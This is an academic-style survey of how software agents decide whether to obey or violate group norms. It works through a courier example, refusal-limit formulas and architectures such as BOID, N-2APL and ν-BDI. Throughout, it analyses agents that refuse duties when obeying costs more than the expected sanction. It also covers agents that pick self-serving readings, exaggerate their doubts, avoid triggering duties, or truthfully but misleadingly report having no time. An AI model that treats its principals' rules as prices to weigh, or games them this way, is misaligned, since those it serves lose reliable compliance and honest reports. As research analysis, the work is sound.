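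Stating the norms helps less when there are many of them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, gave eleven models 96 scenarios and a pool of 200 rules, five of which were relevant to each scenario. The best average score was 54 out of 100 (GPT-5.5) when the five rules came from one source and 50 (Claude Opus 4.6) when they came from several. In 72 percent of answers the model missed at least one relevant rule, and even among the answers that cited all five, 66 percent misapplied a rule. Of the six kinds of complication in the rules, exceptions were the hardest, with about 35 percent correct. The types of error are more informative than the scores, which probably understate what a current agent could do, because Yu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could and newer models have come out since. *RuleTrek* (2026) similarly has separate tests for whether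 an agent can find the right rules in the original documents and whether it can apply rules it has been given.

Exceptions to exceptions are particularly difficult. The cooperative might require delivery unless the battery is below 20 percent, but require it even then if there is a charging post on the route. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules of this form, including an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 spacecraft cases correctly. When the researchers ran the seven failures ten times each, the model was wrong all 70 times, always by rejecting an applicant who qualified. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately cut these errors from seven to four but led it to accept 20 applicants who did not qualify. By April, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name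 had not changed. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine as an alternative to language models, but they have published their scenarios and test code.

The two kinds of error affect refusal differently. A courier that overlooks its exception makes a delivery it did not owe and bears the burden itself, while one that wrongly sees an exception fails to deliver a parcel it owed and believes it has done nothing wrong. A prompt that corrects the first error may cause the second.

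Models that judge other agents can make the same mistakes. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, a language model receives the norms, an agent's recent actions and the reason for a report against it. It answers 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 for no violation. Its instructions forbid assumptions about the wider context. This protects agents from invented norms, but if the record shows that a courier drove past a parcel and omits that its battery was at 15 percent, the model cannot tell that the exception applies.

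### Honest mistakes and convenient readings

A courier makes an honest mistake if it leaves a parcel because its faulty gauge reads 15 percent when the battery is half full. A courier that faces a 12-unit delivery, sees its gauge read 21 percent and remembers that gauges can be wrong may be choosing the interpretation that suits it. So may a courier that decides the parcel beside the van is not really stranded, or that a colleague will surely take it. Honest and self-serving couriers can offer the same excuse, and Slavkovik and colleagues mention excuses both about what the agent knew and about how it classified things.

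An honest agent applies its reading consistently, even when the result is inconvenient. If a courier allows for gauge error at 21 percent, it should also do so at 19, where it might lose the exemption as a result. A longer record gives better evidence of whether a courier is consistent. Obeying costs more than 1 unit on 14 percent of days. If a courier's mistakes were unrelated to cost, the chance that three mistaken exemptions would all fall on those days is 0.14³, or about 0.3 percent. This calculation fails if high-cost days also drain the battery, so the cooperative would have to check for that before accusing anyone.

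Designers can also make it harder for an agent to interpret a norm in whatever way suits its goals. In the architecture of Criado and colleagues, the agent works out which norms are in force without considering its goals, and considers them only later, when it decides whether to comply. Designers could extend this separation to every test of whether a norm applies by having the agent record its answer before it calculates the cost of complying. A language model given the norm, the gauge reading and the price of the delivery in a single prompt has no such separation, but its developer could first use a prompt without the price to ask whether the norm applies.

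## Weighing the cost of obeying against the cost of refusing

On a 12-unit day, with its battery at 60 percent, the courier has a duty to deliver its parcel, and no exception applies. In the model of López y López and colleagues, the courier now deliberates whether to obey, then changes its goals to match its decision.

### Intended and rejected norms

Deliberation begins with the active norms, those the agent has adopted and whose context it believes to hold. López y López and colleagues have the agent separate the active norms that conflict with its current goals from those that do not, because it may treat the two groups differently. The delivery norm conflicts with the courier's goals every day, since every delivery drains the battery. By the end, each active norm is either intended, which means the agent will obey it, or rejected.

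The agent then updates its goals. When it intends a norm, it adds the goals the norm requires and drops any that those goals hinder or that the reward will achieve without further effort. When it rejects a norm, it drops the goals that the punishment will hinder. Suppose the courier wants to run an errand this evening and is saving for a new battery. If it intends the delivery norm, it adds the goal that the parcel arrives and drops the errand. If it rejects the norm, it keeps the errand but drops the new battery, because the fine will use up its savings.

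López y López and colleagues assume for simplicity that punishment always follows a violation, though they acknowledge that an agent may escape it. Under this assumption, the courier abandons its goal of getting a new battery as soon as it decides to refuse, even though the cooperative will detect only half of all refusals. A better program would keep the goal until the fine arrived.

Exceptions cause another problem in Lopez y Lopez's thesis, where an exempt agent adds the norm to its rejected norms and then drops every goal that the punishments for rejected norms would hinder. A courier exempted because its battery is almost empty would therefore stop saving money as if it faced a fine, although it has broken no norm. Keeping a separate list of norms from which the agent is exempt would avoid this.

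### Strategies for choosing

Lopez y Lopez describes nine strategies for deciding which norms to intend:

| Strategy | When the agent obeys a norm |
|---|---|
| Social | Always |
| Rebellious | Never |
| Fearful | When the norm carries a punishment, even a harmless one |
| Greedy | When the norm carries a reward, even a useless one |
| Pressured | When the punishment would hinder more important goals than obeying would |
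| Opportunistic | When the reward would help more important goals than obeying would hinder |
| Simple imitation | When another addressee has obeyed |
| Reasoned imitation | When others gained a reward by obeying and suffered a punishment for violating |
| Reciprocation | When the beneficiaries have kept norms that benefited the agent |

A fearful courier delivers every parcel because the norm carries a fine, and a greedy one delivers none because the cooperative pays no rewards. Neither considers what a delivery costs, whereas pressured and opportunistic agents do. They also recognise that a sanction only works if it affects something they want. Lopez y Lopez gives the example of a mother who promises her child a spinach pie for cleaning his room, a promise that has no effect if he doesn't like spinach.

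The pressured strategy comes closest to the courier's problem. If the courier treats the 8-unit fine as certain, it obeys when obeying costs 1 or 6 and refuses when obeying costs 12. Oddly, when a norm conflicts with none of its goals, a pressured agent still refuses it unless the punishment would hurt the agent, even though obeying would require only some computation.

Lopez y Lopez calls an agent selfish if it responds to both punishments and rewards. According to the text, either one can be enough to make it obey, but the formula requires both. The delivery norm carries no reward, so on a 1-unit day the formula yields neither obedience nor refusal. The version in the text also compares each sanction with the cost separately. Suppose a delivery cost 6 units and earned a reward of 4, and refusing brought a fine of 4. Neither sanction exceeds 6, so the agent would refuse. But it would then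 forgo the reward and pay the fine, a total loss of 8 units, so it would do better to obey. An implementation should add the reward and the punishment before comparing them with the cost.

Imitation is useful to an agent in an unfamiliar group because the agent does not need to know any costs. But once one colleague has obeyed and another has refused, a courier can justify either choice by simple imitation. Lopez y Lopez suggests following the majority instead. An agent using reasoned imitation also considers what happened to the others. A courier that sees a colleague drive past a parcel and escape the fine has an example that favours refusal, but half of all refusals go undetected, so one example is poor evidence of the risk. By keeping count over many refusals, the courier could estimate the probability of detection and use it in a calculation.

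### The refusal limit

Let *c* be the cost of obeying today, *p* the probability that the group detects a refusal, *F* the fine, *q* the chance that a detected refusal leads to expulsion, and *V* the present value of membership from tomorrow onwards, over and above what the agent could get outside the group. Obeying costs *c*. Refusing costs *pF* on average in fines and *pqV* in lost membership. A self-interested agent therefore does better by refusing if

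*c* > *p*(*F* + *qV*)

The right-hand side is the refusal limit. Suppose the courier has nothing to gain outside the cooperative. If it counts only the fine, its limit is ½ × 8 = 4 units, so it refuses when obeying costs 6 or 12 units.

To include expulsion, the courier has to put a value on its future. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95, which means that a unit tomorrow is worth 0.95 units today. A member that always obeys gains 5 − 2 = 3 units a day on average, so

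*V* = 0.95 × 3 / (1 − 0.95) = 57

and the limit is ½ × (8 + 0.1 × 57) = 6.85. The courier now obeys at 6 and refuses only at 12.

A courier that refuses at 12 is not always obedient, however, so it has to recompute *V* for the policy it will actually follow. On 12-unit days it now pays an average of 4 units in fines instead of 12 for the delivery, which raises its average gain to 5 − 0.86 − 0.54 − 0.20 = 3.4 units a day. It also runs a daily risk of expulsion of 0.05 × ½ × 0.1 = 0.0025. Its future is therefore worth

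*V* = 0.95 × 3.4 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9975) = 61.7

and the limit is 7.08. This is still between 6 and 12, so the choice is stable. The same calculation for other policies gives these results:

| Policy | Value of future membership | Refusal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 57.0 | 6.85 |
| Refuse at 12 | 61.7 | 7.08 |
| Refuse at 6 and 12 | 60.0 | 7.00 |
| Always refuse | 9.7 | 4.49 |

Refusing only the 12-unit deliveries is worth the most, and it is the only one of these policies that refuses exactly the deliveries above its own limit. A courier that always refused, for example, would have a limit of 4.49, so it would do better to make the 1-unit deliveries.

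The result depends heavily on how much the agent values the future. With a discount factor of 0.95 a day, a unit two weeks away is worth about half a unit now. If the factor were 0.99, an obedient courier's future would be worth 297 units and its limit would be 18.85, so it would deliver even on the worst days. The result also depends on the agent's alternatives. If an expelled courier could immediately join an equally good cooperative, it would lose nothing by being expelled and the limit would fall back to 4.

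Doubt about whether the norm applies also lowers the limit. Suppose the courier thinks the probability that it has a duty is 0.6, and expects the cooperative to punish it only if it has that duty. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 7.08 = 4.25 units, so the courier leaves the parcel on a day when obeying would cost 6 units. An agent can therefore lower its limit by exaggerating its doubts, which is another reason for it to decide whether the norm applies before it considers the cost.

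### Normative Markov decision processes

The refusal limit works for a single repeated choice with a fixed fine, but in many groups a refusal also changes what the agent can do next. A Markov decision process can represent this with a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities with which each action leads to other states, and rewards. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

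Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, build the sanctions for norm violations into such a process. Their agent first selects the norms that it will consider violating. For each of these, it copies its original process and changes the copy to represent the situation after the sanction, in which some actions may be unavailable or lead to different results. If the group detects violations of a norm with probability *P*, a violating action leads to the sanctioned copy with that probability, and otherwise the agent continues in the original. For the norms that it will not consider violating, the agent deletes the forbidden actions from its own model. It thus regiments itself, so that it doesn't have to weigh up every norm.

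The courier's problem is a small example. Let *W* be the value of being a member at the start of a day, before the courier knows what the delivery will cost. Then *W* is the average, over the three possible costs *c*, of the larger of two quantities:

- obeying: 5 − *c* + 0.95*W*
- refusing: 5 − 4 + 0.95 × 0.95*W*

In the line for refusing, 4 is the average fine, one factor of 0.95 is the discount, and the other is the chance of keeping the membership. The solution is *W* = 64.9. Discounted by a day, this is 61.7, as in the earlier calculation, so the limit is again 7.08. But if the cooperative locked offenders out of the charging post for a week instead of fining them, *F* could not be a single number, because the loss would depend on what the courier needed to do that week. A Markov decision process can include the lockout directly.

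Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) named the extended model a normative Markov decision process and applied it to electronic contracts, with an example from a simulated market for aircraft parts and services. Before signing a contract, an agent can compute its best policy under the norms, the value of the contract, and the risk that following this policy will violate the norms. *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski et al., 2016) later used these models to measure how norms affect an agent's sequences of decisions.

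A courier that refuses every 12-unit delivery has only a 0.25 percent chance of expulsion on an average day, but about a 60 percent chance over a year. The courier accepts this risk because it discounts the future so steeply. An owner who wanted the courier to still be a member next year would have to give it a higher discount factor.

### Whether a norm is more than a price

In all these calculations, a norm affects the agent only through its sanction. Several researchers object that this reduces a norm to its penalty. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that norms remove some of an agent's options or change how it values them, but are also meant to give the agent a goal "that was not at all in their mind". On this view, a courier that delivers only because refusing would cost 7 units has not understood what the norm is for.

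The two views predict different behaviour when violations go undetected. If the cooperative's detection system breaks down, *p* and the refusal limit are both zero. A courier that treats the norm as a price will then drive past its parcel even on a day when complying costs only 1 unit, while one that accepts the norm as a reason will still deliver.

Some researchers have therefore designed deliberative normative agents, which represent norms explicitly. Norms influence which goals and plans such an agent generates, before it weighs any options, as well as which it selects. According to *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2013), Castelfranchi and others described how norms connect to the other parts of such an agent but did not specify a mechanism for deciding whether to comply.

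Criado and colleagues make a related criticism, that the agents of López y López and colleagues have no motive to comply if they know of no sanctions. This is true of the fearful, greedy, pressured and opportunistic strategies but not of all nine. A social agent needs no sanction, and López y López recommends reciprocation particularly for norms that nobody has the job of enforcing. The thesis also replies to a comparison by Conte and Castelfranchi between agents that obey only when they benefit and normative agents that always obey. The selfish and social strategies reproduce these two kinds of agent. But a social agent gives the norm unlimited weight, so it would deliver at any cost. The model has no agent that takes the norm seriously as a reason and can still find the cost too high.

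The objection is also weaker against the model of López y López and colleagues than against the Markov version. In their model, an agent that intends a norm adopts the required goals as its own, and the sanction affects only whether it intends the norm. Fagundes and colleagues state that the agent in their Markov version generates no explicit goals from norms. Norms influence that agent only by changing the expected value of its options.

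Criado and colleagues propose an agent that weighs its self-interest, the enforcement of the norm and its own emotions, such as shame and pride. Different weights produce different personalities. Their example is a software assistant that plans driving routes. Its user may want to break a traffic rule to arrive sooner, but may have to answer for the offence in court. The assistant should decide whether to break the rule roughly as the user would.

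The refusal limit can accommodate such a motive. Let *g* be the weight that the agent gives to keeping the norm for its own sake. It then refuses only if

*c* > *p*(*F* + *qV*) + *g*

The probability of detection does not multiply *g*, because an agent can be ashamed of a refusal that nobody else noticed. With *g* = 6, an obedient courier's limit is 12.85, so it delivers on every day in the example. If detection broke down, its limit would be 6, and it would still make the 1-unit deliveries. This answers the practical side of the objection. A critic could reply that *g* is just another penalty, which the agent imposes on itself, and that somebody still has to choose its value. That is fair, but an agent that may refuse a norm because of its cost needs some point at which the cost outweighs the norm, and *g* makes that point explicit.

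### Costs that share no scale

All of these formulas also assume that the agent can express battery charge, money, trust and duty in the same unit. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) make a related criticism in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, arguing that reward-based treatments of norms lack a principled way to determine which alternatives the norms leave open in a given environment. Purely logical treatments, however, usually assume that the results of actions are certain. Kasenberg and Scheutz combine the two by stating norms as logical formulas inside a Markov decision process.

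In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and penalties, it is hard to decide how large the reward or penalty attached to a norm should be. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld discuss the restraining bolt, a technique that gives an agent an extra reward whenever it satisfies a rule. The technique can fail when the rule is conditional. The rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is logically satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians, so a car could collect rewards by driving slowly on an empty road. In some scenarios the agent either ignores the norm or procrastinates, whatever rewards the designer chooses. Ciabattoni, Neufeld and their colleague Radu Florin Tulcan therefore switched to penalties for violations, but they had to find the right penalties by trial and error.

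Their newer method treats each norm as a separate objective. The designer ranks the norms in case they conflict, and an algorithm calculates how large the penalties must be. An agent that learns optimal behaviour under these penalties will violate the norms as little as possible and give priority to those ranked highest. In a test on a grid, an agent collecting resources had to stay out of dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. It crossed a dangerous area once, because it would otherwise have been stuck at the start. Later it took a safe path, although another crossing would have brought in more resources.

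A designer using this method does not need to know how many units a norm is worth. But the agent breaks a norm only to comply with other norms, never to save itself a cost. A courier trained this way would deliver whether the delivery cost it 12 units or 1,000. To let it refuse, the cooperative would have to add a norm that protects couriers, such as a ban on draining a battery below a certain level, and rank it above the delivery norm.

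Modgil and Luck, in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, offer a different way to avoid a common scale. They warn that the system may perform worse if each agent decides alone whether to comply, and that rigid enforcement may obstruct agents' goals without good reason. Their framework settles the conflict through arguments for and against compliance. The courier might argue that it needs its charge to reach an urgent appointment, and the cooperative might answer that another member could keep the appointment. This helps by bringing in facts the courier did not know, but the parties still need a way to decide which argument is stronger.

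An inexact scale is often good enough, because the courier only needs to know whether a cost is above or below the limit. If it values a delivery at 12 units, that estimate would have to be at least about 70 percent too high for refusing to be the wrong choice. The 6-unit deliveries are closer to the limit, so an underestimate of less than 20 percent could make obeying a mistake.

### Harm to others, precedent and reputation

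The refusal limit counts only the agent's own gains and losses. When the courier refuses on a 6-unit day, it saves itself 6 units, but the group loses a delivery worth 9. The courier happens to make these deliveries with a limit of 7.08, but refuses them with the limit of 4.25 that follows from its doubts. Ignoring harm to others can also lead an agent to obey when it should refuse. Lopez y Lopez gives an example with much more serious harm, in which a robot lawnmower has a norm to keep away from lakes but can avoid hitting a child only by veering towards a lake. If the mower considered only its own losses, it would obey the norm, because the child's injury is not one of them.

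Refusals can also set a precedent. Fagundes and colleagues do not explicitly represent what other agents do, and the courier's calculation likewise assumes that its colleagues will keep delivering whatever it does. By refusing at 12, the courier raises the value of its future from 57 to 61.7. If every member adopted the same policy, one delivery in twenty would fail. If the benefit of membership then fell in proportion, from 5 units a day to 4.75, each member's future would be worth 57.1, and almost all the advantage of refusing would disappear. The policy is more likely to spread if members imitate one another, especially if they see refusals go unpunished.

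Reputation can change the decision even for an agent that cares only about itself. Suppose a courier's colleagues trust it less after a detected refusal, and its benefit falls permanently from 5 units a day to 4. For a courier with a clean record, the limit rises to 12.9, so it delivers even on 12-unit days. A courier that has already lost its colleagues' trust has less to lose, so its limit is 6.2 and it refuses at 12.

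## Building the choice to refuse into an agent's planning

The refusal limit settles one decision about one parcel, but a working agent usually has several goals and norms at once and must turn them into actions before its deadlines pass. In some designs, the agent decides whether to refuse a norm while it forms its goals. In others, it decides while it schedules its plans or compares complete plans.

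### Ranking obligations against desires

BOID, an early design, adds obligations to the beliefs, intentions and desires of a BDI agent and represents each of the four as a set of if-then rules. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues explain in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* that the agent starts from the facts it knows and applies the rules whose conditions hold. It adds their conclusions to the facts, repeats this until nothing new follows, and then passes the result to a planner. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues also include feedback loops so that the agent considers all the effects of an action before committing to it.

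When rules contradict each other, a priority order determines which one prevails. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, define an agent's type by how it resolves these clashes. A social agent puts its obligations before its desires, and a selfish agent does the reverse. (Lopez y Lopez uses "selfish" differently, for an agent that responds to punishments and rewards.)

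Suppose the courier has met a stranded parcel and also wants to run an errand this evening, but its battery will not last for both. It has four rules:

- Obligation: if there is a stranded parcel, deliver it.
- Desire: if it is evening, run the errand.
- Belief: delivering the parcel rules out the errand.
- Belief: running the errand rules out the delivery.

| Step | Social courier | Selfish courier |
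|---|---|---|
| 1 | The obligation adds "deliver" | The desire adds "run the errand" |
| 2 | A belief adds "no errand" | A belief adds "no delivery" |
| 3 | The desire contradicts step 2 and has no effect | The obligation contradicts step 2 and has no effect |
| Goal for the planner | Deliver the parcel | Run the errand |

Both couriers rank their beliefs highest, so neither plans both to deliver and to save its charge. But neither considers how much charge the delivery would use. The social courier would deliver even if it used 1,000 units, and the selfish one would refuse even if it used only 1. A designer can get closer to a refusal limit by ranking individual rules instead of whole components. The rule "if a delivery would use more than 7 units, save the charge" could rank above the delivery obligation, with all other desires below that obligation. Somebody would still have to work out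 the 7-unit limit outside BOID.

Few practical systems have used BOID. Meneguzzi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of robust implementations, the computing time that expressive rules require, and the difficulty of predicting how a large set of rules will interact. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) extend the design as part of a project to make explicit an agent's reasons for adopting and prioritising goals.

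### Scheduling goals and norms together

An agent willing to obey all its norms may still not have time to. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a programming language for BDI agents that have to fit goals and norms into one schedule. The group works out which norms apply and sends each agent its obligations and prohibitions. Both carry sanctions, and obligations also have deadlines. The programmer supplies the agent's plans, the time each one takes, and a single order of priority for goals and sanctions. The agent gives meeting an obligation the same priority as avoiding its sanction, so it can choose to break a norm and accept the sanction.

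The agent builds its schedule as follows:

1. It considers its plans one at a time, starting with the most important.
2. It drops a plan that would break a prohibition more important than the plan itself.
3. If a plan can run alongside others, the agent keeps it as long as it can finish by its deadline.
4. If a plan needs the agent's undivided attention, the agent inserts it among the other plans of this kind in order of deadline. It keeps the new plan only if all of them will still finish on time.

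Alechina and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that reviews papers for conferences and may have to attend to a family emergency. To add numbers to their example, suppose the emergency takes 4 hours and must be over within 5. A review for a major conference takes 3 hours and is due in 6, and a review for a workshop takes 2 hours and is due in 9. The agent ranks the three tasks in that order, so it schedules the emergency first. The conference review would then finish after 7 hours, which is too late, so the agent drops it and accepts the sanction of being blacklisted by the conference. It keeps the workshop review, which would finish after 6 hours. The agent thus violates the more important of its two reviewing obligations because only the less important one fits the schedule. If the emergency took 3 hours, the agent could meet all three deadlines.

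An agent can also accept a sanction to reach a goal if the plan for that goal breaks a prohibition that is no more important than the goal. In either case, N-2APL treats the sanction as certain and does not account for the chance that a violation will go undetected.

The agent abandons an obligation as soon as it cannot meet the deadline, since it will incur the sanction anyway. This can be bad for the group, because a late parcel is usually better than one that never arrives. The group should therefore impose a further sanction for not delivering at all.

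The priorities also rank items without specifying how much more important one is than another. They show that missing a conference review is worse than missing a workshop review, but not whether it is worse than missing two. N-2APL assumes that the more important item outweighs any number of less important ones, so the agent would miss ten workshop reviews to complete one for the conference. It could not represent the courier's comparison between a delivery cost of 12 units and an expected penalty of 7.

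This crude order makes the scheduling fast. Alechina and colleagues note that finding the best possible schedule is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of plans grows. Even if all the plans have the same deadline, the agent faces the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit into a limited space. N-2APL uses a lower standard. The agent may leave out a plan only if it does not fit with plans that are at least as important as it is, or if it breaks a prohibition that is at least as important. Finding such a schedule takes time proportional to the square of the number of plans, so twice as many plans take about four times as long.

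The lower standard can lead to unnecessary violations. Suppose an agent has three equally important obligations and enough time for either the long one or the two short ones. The best schedule contains the two short ones, but an N-2APL agent that happens to consider the long one first will schedule it, have no time for the others, and incur two sanctions instead of one. It can truthfully report that it had no time left, although a better schedule existed.

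The speed also depends on tight restrictions. If prohibitions can expire at a set time, as with a street closed to robots until nine o'clock, the scheduling problem becomes intractable again. The same can happen if some steps in a plan need undivided attention. If the agent does not know how long each part of such a plan takes, it may instead commit to plans it later has to abandon.

### Restricting single steps of a plan

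Some earlier agents obeyed a prohibition by removing every plan that might break it. In *Nu-BDI*, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues object that this limits an agent's autonomy more than the norms require. Their ν-BDI architecture instead restricts individual steps of a plan.

In one example, an agent's plan for a flood is to isolate area *X*, evacuate its people to area *Y* and reroute traffic through area *Z*. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the detour to go through one of the three areas that follow the flooded one. If areas 3 and 6 are unsafe and the flood is in area 2, the agent marks the evacuation step with *Y* ≠ 3 and *Y* ≠ 6, and the rerouting step with 3 ≤ *Z* ≤ 5. It can still use the plan with any values that meet these constraints, and it checks the constraints before it starts.

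The printed rule for turning a prohibition into a mark is mistaken because it negates each condition of the prohibition separately and then requires all the negated conditions to hold. A ban on evacuating people to areas 3 to 6 has the conditions *Y* ≥ 3 and *Y* ≤ 6. Negating both gives *Y* < 3 and *Y* > 6, which no area can satisfy, so the agent would reject every evacuation. An implementation should require at least one of the negated conditions to hold, not all of them. Otherwise it restricts the agent excessively, which ν-BDI is supposed to avoid.

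A ν-BDI agent can also choose to violate a norm. In the 2015 version of the architecture, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, the agent simulates each way of carrying out a plan and gives it a score:

utility = base utility + *f* × *w*₁ − *v* × *w*₂

The base utility is what the plan's goals are worth, *f* and *v* are the numbers of norms the plan fulfils and violates, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights. In the paper's example, the flood is in area 1 and isolating that area makes area 2 unsafe. The agent must not evacuate people to an unsafe area, and it must send emergency services from area 2, 3 or 4. With a base utility of zero and both weights set to 1, its six options score as follows:

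| Evacuate people to | Send services from | Norms fulfilled | Norms violated | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends services from area 4. It needs the simulation because area 2 becomes unsafe only after the plan's first step. The earlier version marks plans using only the norms already in force, so it would miss this prohibition.

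An agent could raise its score by triggering norms that are easy to keep. The winning option, for example, gets one of its two points for not sending people to area 2, which the plan itself made unsafe. Setting *w*₁ to zero removes this incentive. If the base utility is also zero and the agent rejects every option with a negative score, it will never knowingly violate a norm. A designer can therefore switch refusal off without rewriting the program. A more serious weakness is that every violation has the same weight, so the agent would rather break one vital norm than two trivial ones.

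There is little evidence on overhead. According to the earlier paper, the work of marking plans grows with the product of the number of plans, the number of steps in the longest plan, and the number of active norms. An agent with 50 plans of up to 10 steps and 20 active norms would need at most 10,000 checks, which is manageable as long as each check is simple. The 2015 paper describes the overhead as very low and mentions empirical testing, but it reports no timings and leaves a detailed analysis to future work. Its simulation also has to run once for every option, and each choice of area that a plan leaves open multiplies the number of options.

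### Generating and scoring whole plans

An agent that chooses from a library of plans may break a norm only because nobody wrote a better plan. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, have the agent generate its plans from scratch. The designer describes the starting situation and the actions available, with the conditions, effects and duration of each. Every goal has a value and every norm a penalty. A logic program then searches for all sequences of actions that achieve at least one goal, and the agent picks one with the highest score:

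utility = total value of the goals achieved − total penalty for the norms violated

In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 units and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. Building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock carries a penalty of 5. If the agent detects poison in the water, it must stop the supply within 2 time units or incur a penalty of 10. Shams and colleagues compare three plans:

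| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms violated | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital | None | 25 |
| B | Hospital and camp | Shelter ban, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| C | Hospital and camp | None | 25 + 18 = 43 |

An agent that knew only plans A and B would choose B, and it could justify the violations by pointing out that the camp is worth 18 units and the penalties come to 10. With plan C, it could have built the camp without breaking the ban. Whether the agent needs to refuse therefore depends on how widely it has searched for alternatives, which is a good reason to generate plans instead of relying on a library.

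The search depends on how accurately the designer describes the scenario. In the written version of the earthquake scenario, the agent cannot build a shelter while a shock is on record. But it must evacuate the area before it can build, it can evacuate only after it has recorded a shock, and no action clears the record. Taken literally, these rules make the camp impossible and leave only the hospital. The printed program omits the condition on shelters, which is why plans B and C exist.

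An agent in this model can also avoid a norm by never taking the action that triggers it. The duty to stop the water supply begins when the agent detects poison, so an agent that never tests the water never acquires the duty, and its score does not drop. A courier could similarly avoid the delivery norm by not looking for parcels. Shams and colleagues suggest extending the model to norms that depend on the state of the world. The poison itself could then trigger the duty, whether or not the agent had looked for it.

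Generating plans can take a lot of computing. In the earthquake example, the agent can start one of seven actions or none at each of 13 moments, which gives 8¹³, or about 550 billion, combinations. The solver rules out most of them without listing them, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Shams and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. A user has to find a suitable plan length by trial and error, and the program cannot yet revise a plan when circumstances change.

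Unlike N-2APL, this method can represent the courier's decision, because values and penalties are amounts the agent can add up. However, the method treats the penalty as certain, so the designer would have to enter the expected loss of about 7 units instead of the 8-unit fine.

### Norms that an agent cannot keep

Even an agent that intends to obey every norm may be unable to. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, describe a rescue robot that joins a team whose members must report that they have searched a room before they move to another. Giving the robot a goal of reporting would not be enough, because it might send the report too late. Their mechanism therefore works on top of the robot's ordinary decision-making, blocking actions that the norms forbid and inserting actions that they require. If no permitted action is left, the robot stops.

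Stopping can violate a norm. In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015), a care robot must leave a patient's room as soon as the family comes in, and must hold a device as soon as the physician asks. If both happen at once and the robot shuts down, it violates both norms. The paper calls an agent weakly compliant if every action it takes before stopping satisfies the norms. A strongly compliant agent satisfies them at every step of every possible run and never has to stop.

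Van Riemsdijk and colleagues show that not every agent can strongly comply with every set of norms. An agent does so exactly when none of its runs leads to a state of conflict, of which there are three kinds:

- In a practical conflict, a norm requires an action that the agent cannot perform.
- In a prohibition conflict, one norm requires an action that another forbids.
- In an obligation conflict, norms require two different actions at the same moment.

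Some sets of norms are safe for any agent, meaning that the agent can always comply with them. Norms that only forbid actions are safe because the agent can comply by waiting. Norms that require actions are safe as long as each applies only when the agent can perform the action, and no two apply at once. The cooperative's delivery norm does not meet this standard because it has an exception for a low battery but none for a locked gate, so a courier willing to deliver may still violate it.

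The agent may have contributed to a violation of this kind, even though the violation is not a refusal. The mechanism checks only the current state and the next step, because looking further ahead takes more computing. A courier might therefore drive into a dead end where it cannot carry out its next duty, although another route would have avoided this. The 2013 paper also does not specify which norm an agent should break when it cannot keep them all. A designer could combine this mechanism with one of the scoring methods, using the scores only when the agent has no compliant action left.

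### What each design can explain

The group will want to know why an agent refused. Each design leaves different information for the agent to draw on:

| Design | What the agent needs | Cost of running it | Possible explanation for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOID | Rules and their order of priority | High with expressive rules | A higher-ranked rule overrode the obligation |
| N-2APL | Deadlines, durations, and an order of goals and sanctions | Grows with the square of the number of plans | More important plans left no time |
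| ν-BDI (2015) | The effects of each action, and weights for norms | Grows with the options, steps and norms | Every compliant option scored lower |
| Shams and colleagues | All possible actions, and values for goals and penalties | Can grow exponentially with the length of the plan | The best compliant plan would have achieved less, by a stated amount |
| Van Riemsdijk and colleagues | The norms, and the actions possible in each state | Low, since it looks one step ahead | The norms conflicted, or the required action was impossible |

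The explanation from BOID is the least informative, because it only repeats the order that the programmer chose. N-2APL's explanation is easier to check, since deadlines are public and others can time the agent's work, but it does not rule out a better schedule. The method of Shams and colleagues gives the most useful explanation to a group that wants to know how much the agent would have lost by obeying. But that amount depends on values that the agent's owner supplied, and an owner can make almost any refusal look worthwhile by exaggerating the value of an errand.

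### Norm reasoning in language-model agents

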